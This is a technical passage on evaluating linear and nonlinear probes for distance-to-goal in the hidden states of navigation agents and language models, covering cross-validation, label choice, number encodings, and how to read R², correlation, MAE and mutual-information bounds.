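Researchers usually try a range of penalties and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out training data. Choosing the penalty on the test data would make the test score too optimistic. *MotionMEM* divides the episodes into five folds and predicts each fold with a probe fitted on the other four. It computes the means, standard deviations and principal components on those four folds only, and divides their episodes again into four inner folds to choose the penalty. It also gives every episode equal weight in the fit and in the score, so that long episodes, which in a maze are often the ones where the agent got lost, don't dominate.

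The inner folds should follow the same rule as the outer split. If the final test uses new mazes but the researcher selects the penalty on a random split of rows, the validation folds will contain near-copies of the training rows, which will make a tiny penalty look best. That penalty will then be far too small for new mazes. Too large a penalty also lowers the score, and in Tipton's simulations, overshooting the best value lowered it more than undershooting by the same factor.

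### Two encoders under one protocol

The fitting procedure can matter a lot even when the signal is very strong, as a reproduction of LeWorldModel shows. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a world model, a network that learns from images to predict the results of actions. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt it for TwoRoom, an environment in which a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. The model's encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers. The original paper reports that a linear probe can recover the dot's position from these numbers with a correlation of about 0.996.

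Singh trained versions of the model on images and actions prepared in different ways, and ran a probe after every pass through the training data. The R² for position was between 0.9922 and 0.9974 for one version and between 0.9305 and 0.9525 for another. A reader of those logs would conclude that the second version's encoder represented position less well.

Singh then tested both encoders on the same 4,000 frames, which neither had seen in training, fitting a ridge probe on 80% of them and scoring it on the rest. The R² was 0.9977 for one encoder and 0.9971 for the other, and an MLP probe scored 0.9994 on both. The earlier gap of about five percentage points therefore came from the measurement. Singh attributes it to the much smaller samples used for the probes during training, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. But Singh had also corrected the stored statistics of a normalization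 layer in both encoders before the new test, so the number of samples may not account for the whole change.

Position in TwoRoom is an easy target, with a true R² close to 1, so the distortion was small. The same shortage of samples would distort the R² more for a quantity that the hidden state encodes more weakly.

The reproduction also shows why the source of the hidden states matters. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the original. The model's encodings of those images were about 25 times farther from the training data than the training frames were from each other, and the planner did worse than random actions. Throughout, a linear probe for position had an R² of 0.99, because Singh fitted and scored it on frames from the original environment.

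## When the agent stores something other than the distance

A distance probe can have a low R² even with unlimited data and the best possible weights. The hidden state may contain a different kind of distance from the one the researcher used as the label. It may also contain the labeled distance, or everything needed to compute it, in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

### Kinds of distance

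Take a room of 5×5 cells in which a wall fills the middle column except for the bottom row. The agent is in the second column and third row, counting from the top left, and the goal is in the fourth column and second row. The agent mistakenly expects a gap at the top of the wall, so it walks up first, finds no gap, and has to come back down. At the start of this trip, "distance to the goal" could refer to any of these quantities:

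| Quantity | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 2.2 cells | The two positions |
| Manhattan distance | 3 steps | The two positions |
| Shortest-path distance | 7 steps | The positions and the walls |
| Steps the agent will take | 11 steps | The positions, the walls and the agent's policy |
| Distance the agent believes | 5 steps | The positions and the walls as the agent pictures them |
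| Optimal value, with γ at 0.9 | 0.48 | The shortest-path distance and γ |
| Value under the agent's own policy | 0.31 | The steps the agent will take and γ |

Arghal and colleagues used the shortest-path distance as their label, but an agent's training can favour encoding another of these quantities. For example, an agent that learns to estimate its own future reward would benefit from encoding the 11 steps it will actually take.

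A mismatch between the stored quantity and the label lowers R² only when the relation between them varies from case to case. If an agent's routes were always exactly 1.5 times as long as the shortest path, a linear probe could correct for that with its weight and still have an R² of 1. If the stored quantity is the only relevant thing in the hidden state, a linear probe's R² is the squared correlation between that quantity and the label.

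Real agents do take detours of varying length. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in simulation and ran it on a robot in a real building, where it reached the goal in 92.5% of episodes. The ratio of the shortest path's length to the length of the path driven averaged 0.611 with failures counted as zero, which means it averaged about 0.66 over successful episodes. In a simulated copy of the building, the average over successful episodes was 0.82.

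*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* compares travel time with path length in recorded trajectories from the two-room environment TwoRoom. The time between two states had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest feasible path between them, where 1 would mean the same ordering. For states on opposite sides of the doorway, the correlation was 0.78. This drop suggests that travel time and path length differ most where walls affect the route, although some of it could come from looking at a narrower set of pairs.

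### Perfect coordinates and an R² of 0

The R² values in the next table are original calculations for idealized hidden states, not measurements of real agents. The calculations assume an open square grid, unlimited data, and an agent and a goal each placed in a random cell unless the table says otherwise. The label is the Manhattan distance, which equals the shortest-path distance when there are no walls.

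| What the hidden state contains | R² of a linear probe |
|---|---|
| Column and row of the agent and of the goal | 0 |
| The same, with the goal always in one corner | 1 |
| One unit for each possible agent cell and one for each possible goal cell | At most about 0.20 |
| Squared horizontal offset and squared vertical offset | About 0.91 |

In the first row, the hidden state contains four exact numbers that determine the distance, which is the absolute difference between the columns plus the absolute difference between the rows. A linear probe can add and subtract but cannot take absolute values, and this alone reduces its R² to exactly 0.

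The reason is symmetry. Mirroring the grid from left to right moves an agent in a high-numbered column to a low-numbered one, but doesn't change its distance to the goal. Every arrangement is as likely as its mirror image, so the agent's column has zero covariance with the distance. The same holds for the other three coordinates. The best weights are therefore all zero, and the probe predicts the mean distance for every arrangement. The same argument applies to straight-line distance, and to shortest-path distance in mazes if each maze is as likely as its mirror images.

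If the goal is always in the top-left corner, the distance is the agent's column plus its row, minus 2. R² is then 1, even though the agent's encoding of positions hasn't changed. Two researchers studying the same agent could therefore report a perfect score and a complete failure only because they put the goal in different places.

The code in the third row is called one-hot. One unit is active for the agent's cell, another for the goal's cell, and all the others are zero. A linear probe can give each agent cell a number and each goal cell a number, and add the two. The best it can do is to learn that central cells are closer to everything on average. To see how much this helps, treat one axis as a line of length 1, with the agent at $x$ and the goal at $y$:

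$$\mathrm{Var}(|x-y|) = \tfrac{1}{18}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,|x-y| \mid x\,]\big) = \tfrac{1}{180}$$

Along the first axis, the variance of the distance is 1/18. The agent's position explains 1/180, which is a tenth of that variance, and the goal's position explains another tenth, for a total of 0.20. The ratio is the same along the second axis. On a grid with n cells to a side, the exact value is $(n^2-4)/(5(n^2+2))$, or 0.19 for an 11×11 grid.

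With squared offsets, the sign problem disappears and only a curve remains. The covariance between $|x-y|$ and its square is 2/45, and the variance of the square is 7/180. This gives

$$R^2 = \frac{(2/45)^2}{(1/18)(7/180)} \approx 0.91$$

All the hidden states in the table determine the distance exactly. Their scores differ only because the arithmetic left for the probe differs.

Real agents differ in the same way. If Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent copied its inputs into its hidden state, it would have roughly the code in the first row, and a linear probe for straight-line distance would do badly. The same probe would do very well on Dwivedi and colleagues' agent if that agent copied its inputs, because its sensors supply the distance directly.

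Janny and colleagues' agent is an intermediate case. It receives the goal's position relative to its starting point, and the researchers trained an additional linear output to predict the goal's position relative to the robot as it moves. If this output is accurate, the hidden state contains the two relative coordinates in linear form. A linear probe still could not predict distance from these coordinates if goals were equally common in opposite directions. The solution is to decode the two coordinates with linear probes and calculate the distance from them.

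### Value and belief

Suppose an agent encodes its exact optimal value, $0.9^d$, and nothing else about distance. A linear probe has to fit a straight line to a curve, and how well that works depends on the range of distances in the data. These figures are again original calculations, for distances that are equally common across the range:

| Discount factor γ | Range of distances | R² of a linear probe |
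|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0–30 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0–100 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0–100 | 0.98 |

With γ at 0.9, going from 5 to 6 steps lowers the value by about 0.06, but going from 50 to 51 lowers it by only 0.0005, so a linear probe cannot distinguish 50 steps from 100. With γ at 0.99, the value falls in much more of a straight line over the same range.

A researcher who suspects a code like this can use $\gamma^d$ as the label, which would bring R² to 1 in all three rows. Taking the logarithm of the decoded value also works when there is no noise. But if the stored value is off by 0.01, the recovered distance is off by less than a fifth of a step when the goal is 5 steps away, and by more than two steps when it is 30 steps away. So a low R² over long distances may come partly from stored values that are too imprecise to recover the distance accurately.

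An agent can also encode a precise distance that is wrong, because it has misjudged its position or the layout. Suppose the true distance is the believed distance plus an error that is independent of the belief, with a standard deviation of 2 steps. No probe that reads only the belief can predict the error, so its average squared error is at least 4. If the true distance has a variance of 13.7, which is about right for an open 11×11 grid, then

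$$R^2 \le 1 - \frac{4}{13.7} \approx 0.71$$

This limit also applies to MLP probes, but it depends on the assumption about the error. If the error is instead independent of the true distance, and both are normally distributed, the limit is 13.7/17.7, or about 0.77.

Janny and colleagues' robot can have mistaken beliefs about its position, because it has to rely on two estimates, one from its wheels and one from a laser scan. If a label were based on the robot's true position, errors in those estimates would look like errors in the hidden state.

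Measuring the agent's belief separately is difficult. For GPT-OSS-20B, one could use the length of the shortest path on the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded as the label. But that map comes from the same hidden state that the probe reads, so a flexible enough probe could predict the label even if the agent had never computed a distance. A more informative test would be to close a door where the agent can't see it and check whether the probe's predictions match the old layout or the new one.

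### A route instead of a number

An agent may also store its route, leaving the distance implicit in the number of cells along the route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that seems to do something like this. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, here with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. The network has a separate block of units for each square. A linear probe on a square's block can predict with fair accuracy whether the agent will visit that square again and in which direction it will then leave.

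The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the network's own value estimate. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so this value depends strongly on the number of moves remaining.

| What the probe reads | R², range over layers |
|---|---|
| All 100 squares, with separate weights | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average over all squares | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

The network and the label are the same in every row. The researchers think the first two probes are probably counting the squares the agent will step on, which would almost fully determine the value. Averaging preserves that count. If each block had a unit that was 1 on the route and 0 elsewhere, its average over 100 squares would be the number of route squares divided by 100. A single square could only show whether the route crosses it. The network also feeds averages over the whole grid back to every square,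 which may explain why single squares still score 41% or more.

In Sokoban, a count of the squares on the stored route misses repeat visits. In a maze, the count would give the distance exactly, because a shortest path never visits a cell twice. A researcher who probed only one position might get a low R² and miss the stored route.

Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the single-square probes were reading the values of alternative plans, and found no such pattern. They take this as one reason to think the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. They have low confidence in that conclusion and note that the network might search in another way. Their caution seems right, because the score depended so much on what the probe read.

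### Labels from the agent's point of view

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without ever showing it a board or telling it the rules. After it had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

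Li and colleagues then probed the hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. An MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

That conclusion depended on the label. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies at any layer:

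| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m \times t$ is +1. If both values of $t$ are equally common for each value of $m$, the colour has zero covariance with $m$, and a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can't predict it, but an MLP can learn the product. Empty squares don't depend on whose turn it is, which is probably why the linear probe for colour still got most squares right.

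Nanda and colleagues also edited the hidden states by adding the probe's directions to them, for instance to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. Judged against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The new labels are therefore unlikely to have been merely convenient for the probe.

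For a navigating agent, the equivalent choice is between map directions and directions relative to the agent's heading. Suppose the hidden state encodes how far ahead and how far to the right the goal is, and the agent is equally likely to face north, east, south or west. By the same reasoning as for Othello, a linear probe for the goal's eastward offset has an R² of 0. The distance is the same in both frames, but a researcher who calculates it from decoded coordinates has to choose the right frame.

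The Othello case also supports using linear probes, because the network turned out to have a linear code. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information in linear form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which repeats the Othello work with larger models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral, quotes a similar explanation. If linear probes fail for every plausible label, that is better evidence against a stored distance than failure on one label.

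### Distances as digits

A language-model agent that has counted its steps in writing might encode the result as a number. Language models seem to encode numbers partly as repeating patterns. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe predicted a point on a circle on which the ten digits are evenly spaced, so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

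In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999 before any further processing. A probe designed for sine waves identified the numbers almost perfectly in most models, and consistently did better than linear regression, regression on a logarithmic scale, and a probe based on binary digits. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this to the hidden states of six models reading ordinary text, and found accuracies above 90% in most cases. They treat the best probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately the model represents the number.

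However, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, by Zhu, Dai and Sui, reports that linear probes can extract the numbers in addition problems from a model's hidden states. The conflict is smaller than the titles suggest because, as Levy and Geva point out, the linear predictions correlate strongly with the true numbers but rarely match them exactly. A probe that is always off by 3 on numbers between 0 and 999 has an R² above 0.999 and an accuracy of 0. These studies show that linear probes can miss exact values, which is a different failure from a low R².

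R² would fall further if the hidden state had only the digit circles and no linear component. Suppose it encodes distances from 0 to 99 as two perfect circles, one for the tens and one for the units, and every distance is equally common. The sine and cosine of a digit's angle explain about 63% of the variance in that digit, so a linear probe for the distance has an R² of about 0.63 (an original calculation). Decoding the digits separately would still recover every distance exactly.

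### Probes for other codes

If a linear probe fails because of the form of the code, the researcher can change the form of the probe. The simplest extension is a bilinear probe. It takes one vector $a$ for the agent's position and another vector $g$ for the goal's, and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other:

$$\hat{d} = a^\top W g$$

With one-hot codes, this formula looks up one entry of the table $W$. The probe can therefore store the distance between every pair of cells and reach an R² of 1 where a linear probe gets 0.20. This works for any fixed maze, including one with walls. But an 11×11 grid requires 14,641 entries, and the probe learns nothing about pairs of cells that are missing from its training data. If the agent stores its exact column and row and the goal's instead of one-hot codes, and these are measured from the centre, multiplying the agent's coordinates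 by the goal's gives an R² of about 0.72 on a large open grid. Adding the square of each coordinate raises this to 0.92.

Often there is no separate vector for the goal. A researcher can then give the probe the products of all pairs of units within a single hidden state, but a hidden state of 2,880 numbers has about 4.1 million such products. The data shortage that affects linear probes would be far worse with this many inputs, so the researcher has to reduce the hidden state's dimension first or restrict the probe's weights.

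Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, devised a more specific probe for distances. They wanted to know whether language models encode the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Their probe applies a learned matrix $B$ to the two words' hidden states and takes the squared distance between the results:

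$$\hat{d} = \lVert B(a - g) \rVert^2$$

Hewitt and Manning used the same matrix for every sentence and trained it to minimize the difference between the predicted and true tree distances over all pairs of words. On hidden states from BERT-large, the predicted distances recovered up to 82.5% of the links in the trees. A comparison network with a random, untrained layer reached 59.8%. They acknowledge that a deep network would almost certainly recover the trees more accurately. They chose a restrictive probe because its success supports the claim that the arrangement of the hidden states itself reflects distance in the tree.

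Squared distance can represent the number of steps exactly. Suppose each column number is encoded as a list of switches, each 0 or 1, with one switch on for column 2, two for column 3, and so on. The number of steps between two columns is then the number of switches that differ, which is also the squared distance between their lists. With a second list for the rows of the grid, the total is the Manhattan distance. A suitable $B$ can turn one-hot codes into these switches, so the squared-distance probe also reaches an R² of 1 on an open grid.

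A similar construction works for a maze without loops, because such a maze is a tree. Each passage between neighbouring cells gets a switch, which is on for every cell that lies beyond that passage from a fixed starting cell. Any two cells then differ in exactly the switches for the passages on the path between them. If the maze has loops, an exact fit is not guaranteed. The switches are also specific to one maze. For a single $B$ to work across mazes, the agent's hidden states would already have to reflect the paths in each maze, which would be much stronger evidence that the agent represents the layout.

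A text grid suits this test because each cell is a token with its own hidden state, like a word in a sentence. The researcher could train the probe on pairs of cells and check it on new mazes. Reading order matters, though, because the hidden state at an upper cell can't reflect walls in the rows below.

The squared-distance probe gives the same output in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way door or a ledge that the agent can jump down from but not climb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes the related point that squared distances do not capture the type and direction of grammatical links between words. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) relaxes a different restriction by replacing the linear map $B$ with a nonlinear one.

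### Distance between hidden states

Without the learned matrix, the squared-distance probe measures how far apart two hidden states are. Some planners use this measure to choose their actions, and *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* shows that it can fail badly. In its experiment with LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, the planner predicted the hidden state at the end of many action sequences and picked the sequence whose final state was closest to the hidden state of the goal. It reached the goal in only 1.7% of trials, although a linear probe could recover the dot's position from the same hidden states almost perfectly.

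The problem was the measure of distance. The directions that encode position contributed only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance between hidden states, so other differences dominated the choice of actions. The paper then changed only the measure:

| Distance used to choose actions | Trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 1.7% |
| Only the directions that encode position | 90.8% |
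| Everything except those directions | 1.7% |
| Position decoded by the linear probe | 94.2% |

Rankings of imagined plans show the same contrast. On one set of plans, the distance between whole hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the true remaining path length, while the distance between decoded positions had a correlation of 0.86. A researcher who measured only the distance between hidden states would have seen no sign that they contained anything about distance to the goal.

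The paper's solution is a small network that takes two hidden states and predicts how many time steps separate them in recorded trajectories. Planning with its predictions succeeded in 96.7% of trials in the paper's main comparison, against 7.0% for the original measure. When the researchers shuffled the time labels during training, success fell to 0%. The network never received shortest-path distances, but it learned a useful substitute from the steps the recorded agent took.

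### When an MLP probe also fails

An MLP probe can in principle approximate all of the formulas above, so it is a natural next step after a linear probe fails. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* demonstrates this in a controlled test with CartPole, where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. A fixed nonlinear function scrambled the five numbers that describe the cart and pole without losing information. A planner then used the scrambled numbers and a simulator that was exact until noise was added.

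Even with no noise, a ridge probe did poorly at recovering the original five numbers, while an MLP probe had an R² of 1. The planner's internal model was correct by construction, so a low linear R² does not show that an agent lacks a model. These probes predicted the cart and pole's state rather than a distance, but the same reasoning applies. Conversely, when the numbers were unscrambled and the simulator was noisy, both probes still had an R² of 1, but the planner's reward fell.

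In the same paper, LeWorldModel solved the task when trained on inputs with no scrambling or one layer of scrambling, but failed with two or three layers. A code can therefore contain all the information about the environment and still be hard for a network to learn from. This makes heavily scrambled codes less plausible in a successful agent, though it doesn't rule out simple nonlinear ones like squared offsets or values.

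If the MLP probe fails as well, the agent may still store the information needed to compute the distance, because training may not find the right formula from the available data even if the MLP can represent it. An MLP can approximate any linear formula, so the best possible MLP probe should score at least as high as the best linear one. Yet Arghal and colleagues' MLP probes had a lower R² than their linear probes both before and after reasoning. If the difference is more than noise, it must come from how they trained the MLP probes. For example, they may have used too little data or minimized a different kind of error.

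The number studies provide another example. Kadlčík and colleagues report that earlier attempts by Zhu and colleagues to decode numbers with linear and multi-layer probes both had low accuracy. Probes that assumed a repeating pattern succeeded with only about a thousand different numbers to learn from, because the researchers had built the right form into the probe and it did not have to be learned from the data.

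This approach requires guessing correctly how the model encodes the number, and a probe based on a wrong guess can fail even on a very capable model. The sine-wave probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the usual wave pattern. But that model made errors on only 0.05% of addition problems and 0.37% of subtraction problems, so it must represent numbers accurately somehow. Kadlčík and colleagues accept that their method doesn't apply to it.

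If the hidden state contains the positions and walls but not the distance, an MLP probe has to learn how to find shortest paths using only the mazes the researcher has collected. A low R-squared may then mean only that the probe failed to learn this, even though the agent's hidden state contained the whole layout.

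## What R² reports

Two probes that miss by the same number of steps can have very different R² values, because R² also depends on how much the true distances in the test data vary.

### Two predictors in one formula

Dividing both sums in the definition of R² by the number of test rows gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the probe's squared errors. The variance of the labels, Var(d), is the MSE of always guessing the mean distance. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the held-out $R^2$ as a comparison between a prediction model and a "null model" that always guesses the average outcome in the training data.

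R² cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A least-squares probe can't have a negative R² on its training data, because setting every weight to zero and predicting the mean is always an option. On new data, the fitted weights can do worse than predicting the mean, which makes R² negative. Causes include overfitting to a small sample and a shift between the training and test mazes.

The shift matters because R² can be measured against either the training mean or the test mean. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, a guide to similar methods for brain recordings, uses the test mean. Suppose the distances average 12 steps in the training mazes and 9 in the test mazes, and the test distances have a variance of 15. A probe that has learned nothing and always predicts 12 has an R² of 0 against the training mean and −0.6 against the test mean. The two means are nearly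 equal under a random split but can differ when the data is split by maze.

### Squared correlation

Some papers report the correlation r between predicted and true distances, or its square. Squared correlation ignores any constant bias and any error of scale. In the five-cell corridor, with true distances from 0 to 4, it is perfect for all of these predictions:

| Predictions | Squared correlation | R² |
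|---|---|---|
| True distance plus 3 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Twice the true distance | 1 | −2 |
| Halfway between the true distance and the mean | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reversed: 4 for 0, 3 for 1, and so on | 1 | −3 |

The general relation is

$$R^2 = r^2 - (r - k)^2 - \frac{b^2}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

where k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true distances, and b is the average error. R² therefore never exceeds r².

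R² and squared correlation are equal for a least-squares probe on its own training data, because the fit has already removed any bias or error of scale. Tipton shows how much they can differ on held-out data. At the sample size where a least-squares model predicts no better than the mean, its squared correlation is still about half the true R². A probe on 2,880 units with a true R² of 0.8 reaches that point at about 3,600 samples, where its R² is 0 and its squared correlation is about 0.4. The predictions contain information about the target but vary too widely, and moving each one halfway to the mean would raise R² to 0.4. With ridge regression at the best penalty, the two measures nearly agree.

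Squared correlation ignores errors in scale, which are the probe's fault, so it's useful for testing whether the hidden state contains any information about distance. It's a poor measure of accuracy, as the reversed predictions show. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* reports that many disciplines still use it as one, despite repeated advice against it.

Readers also have to check which measure a paper reports. *Do you know your r2?* compares three definitions of r² on simulated predictions with a constant bias or a wrong slope. The original LeWorldModel paper reports a correlation of 0.996, which should be squared, giving 0.992, before it is compared with the R² of 0.9977 from Singh's reproduction. The correlation in Singh's reproduction was 0.9988, and its square almost equals the R², so those predictions had very little bias or scale error.

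### The range of distances

Suppose a probe's errors are typically 3 steps, giving an MSE of 9. R² is then 0.1 if the labels have a variance of 10, and 0.82 if they have a variance of 50.

Differences of this size arise between ordinary grids. The next table gives the R² for two values of the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. It assumes open grids with the agent and goal in random cells. The figures are original calculations.

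| Cells to a side | Variance of distance | R² with RMSE of 2 steps | R² with RMSE of 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.28 | −0.62 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 25.1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 49.1 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent represents distance well in large grids and not at all in small ones, even though the errors are the same size in both. Real probes may make larger errors in larger grids, which would offset some of the increase in R².

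Which steps the researcher records also affects the variance of the labels. If every episode starts about 20 steps from the goal and the researcher keeps only the first step, the labels hardly vary, so even small errors produce a low R². Keeping every step adds shorter distances, which raises the variance.

Hawinkel and colleagues note that R² has no units, so it can be compared across outcomes measured in different units. This does not make scores from different mazes comparable, because, as they also point out, the held-out score depends on the joint distribution of the outcome and predictors. If a paper reports the variance of its labels, readers can avoid this problem by multiplying the variance by 1 − R² to recover the MSE.

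### Pooled and within-maze scores

Most studies pool the test steps from all mazes and compute one R². A probe can then score well by distinguishing mazes with long routes from mazes with short ones, without tracking the agent's progress through any of them.

In an equal mix of open 7×7 and 15×15 grids, the mean distance is about 4.6 in the small grids and 10.0 in the large ones. A probe that decodes only the grid's size and predicts the mean distance for that size has a pooled R² of 0.32, but an R² of 0 within either size.

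A within-maze R² keeps the same squared errors but compares them with a stronger rival, which guesses the mean distance of each maze:

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{pooled}}}{1 - B}$$

Here B is the share of the variance in distance that lies between mazes. With a pooled R² of 0.42, the within-maze R² is about 0.28 if B is 0.2 and about 0.03 if B is 0.4. The within-maze R² is never higher than the pooled one. It is also a strict test, because the probe must use the hidden state to estimate each maze's average distance, whereas the baseline is given that average.

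Computing a separate R² for each maze and averaging the results is less reliable, because a maze with little variation in distance can have a very negative score. For example, nine mazes at 0.8 and one at −5 average 0.22. R² is also undefined when all the labels in a maze are equal. In that case, according to the documentation page *sklearn.metrics.r2 score*, the widely used software library scikit-learn returns 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any others, so the average may include these substituted values. The formula above avoids both problems by summing the errors over all mazes before dividing.

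### Why MAE can favour a different probe

MAE counts an error of 9 steps as three times as bad as an error of 3. R² counts it as nine times as bad. Suppose two probes make ten predictions each, on labels with a variance of 15:

| Errors | MAE | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors of 3 steps | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| Nine errors of 2 steps and one of 9 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 0.22 |

The second probe has a better MAE but a worse R². Its predictions are closer to the true value nine times out of ten, but a monitor that relied on it would occasionally be badly wrong, so which probe is better depends on the purpose.

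The training objective can also favour one measure. The guess that minimizes squared error is the mean of the distances compatible with the hidden state, while the guess that minimizes absolute error is their median. A probe trained on absolute error therefore tends to do better on MAE than on R².

This could explain the results for GPT-OSS-20B, where the MLP probe's MAE improved after reasoning while its R² fell. For instance, the model might have counted the steps correctly on most grids but followed a wrong route on a few, so that its later hidden states contained mostly accurate distances and some very inaccurate ones.

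If all four scores that Arghal and colleagues published come from the same test rows, the MLP probe's errors after reasoning included unusually large misses. An MSE can never be smaller than the square of the MAE, so the linear probe's results before reasoning imply a label variance of at least about 20. The MLP probe's RMSE after reasoning was then at least about 3.5 steps, which is more than 1.3 times its MAE of 2.67. For normally distributed errors, the ratio would be 1.25.

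But Arghal and colleagues don't give the error distribution or the distance probes' training objective, so this explanation is only a possibility. If the test rows differed between the two stages, a change in label variance could have lowered R² instead.

### How much information a score guarantees

R² also sets a minimum on how much information the hidden state contains about distance. The usual measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. It is often expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

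Write S for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The information that the hidden state h contains about the distance d is the uncertainty before seeing h minus the uncertainty after:

$$I(d;h) = S(d) - S(d \mid h)$$

The probe computes its prediction from h, so anyone who knows h also knows the prediction. The only uncertainty left is about the probe's error, $d - \hat{d}$. This remaining uncertainty can't exceed the entropy of the errors taken as a whole. Among all errors with a given MSE, normally distributed ones have the highest entropy, so

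$$S(d \mid h) \le S(d - \hat{d}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \cdot \text{MSE})$$

If the label is itself normally distributed, its entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{Var}(d))$. Subtracting gives

$$I(d;h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\text{MSE}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$$

An R² of 0.42 therefore guarantees at least about 0.39 bits of information, and an R² of 0.998 guarantees at least about 4.5. The bound applies to both linear and MLP probes. *Mutual Information Learned Regressor* (2022) uses the reverse form, a textbook result that gives the minimum error of any estimator from the available information.

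*Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (Bowsher and Voliotis, 2014) proves a version with squared correlation in place of R². It requires only one of the two variables to be normal, so the probe's predictions can have any distribution. Because squared correlation is never lower than R², this version can guarantee more information. For the overfitted probe with an R² of 0 and a squared correlation of 0.4, it guarantees about 0.37 bits.

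The bound requires the label to be normally distributed. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrects an earlier claim that it holds for all distributions. Suppose an agent is at the goal in 99% of the recorded steps and 100 steps away in the rest, and its hidden state shows which. R² is 1, so the formula gives an infinite lower bound, but the hidden state carries only 0.08 bits of information about the distance.

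For labels that are not normally distributed, one can use their actual entropy in the subtraction, as in Shannon's lower bound, which *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit* (2017) describes. If distances are spread evenly over a long range, the guarantee falls by about 0.25 bits, so an R² of 0.42 guarantees only 0.14 bits.

Foster and Grassberger also give a bound for rank correlation that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A rank correlation of 0.64 implies at least about 0.37 bits. Their method breaks ties by adding a little random noise, which is useful here because many steps share the same distance.

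All these bounds are minimums, and no R² sets a maximum. An agent that stores its own coordinates and the goal's on an open 11×11 grid has all 3.9 bits of information about the distance, yet a linear probe has an R² of 0. Even the best possible MLP probe can have an R² of 0. If a hidden state showed how far the distance was from its average but not whether it was above or below, and both were equally likely, the best guess under squared error would always be the average.

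Foster and Grassberger found low correlation alongside high mutual information in real measurements of gene activity. Two genes had rank correlations below 0.1 with the cancer gene BCL6, but their estimated mutual information with it was above 0.43 bits, more than a rank correlation of 0.64 would guarantee. The plots suggest two populations of cells that behave differently.

Very different hidden states could therefore produce a score of 0.42. A complete map could give a lower R² than a code that contained only whether the goal was nearer or farther than average. For normally distributed distances, that code would give an R² of about 0.64, which is higher than any of Arghal and colleagues' four scores.

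### Measures to report beside R²

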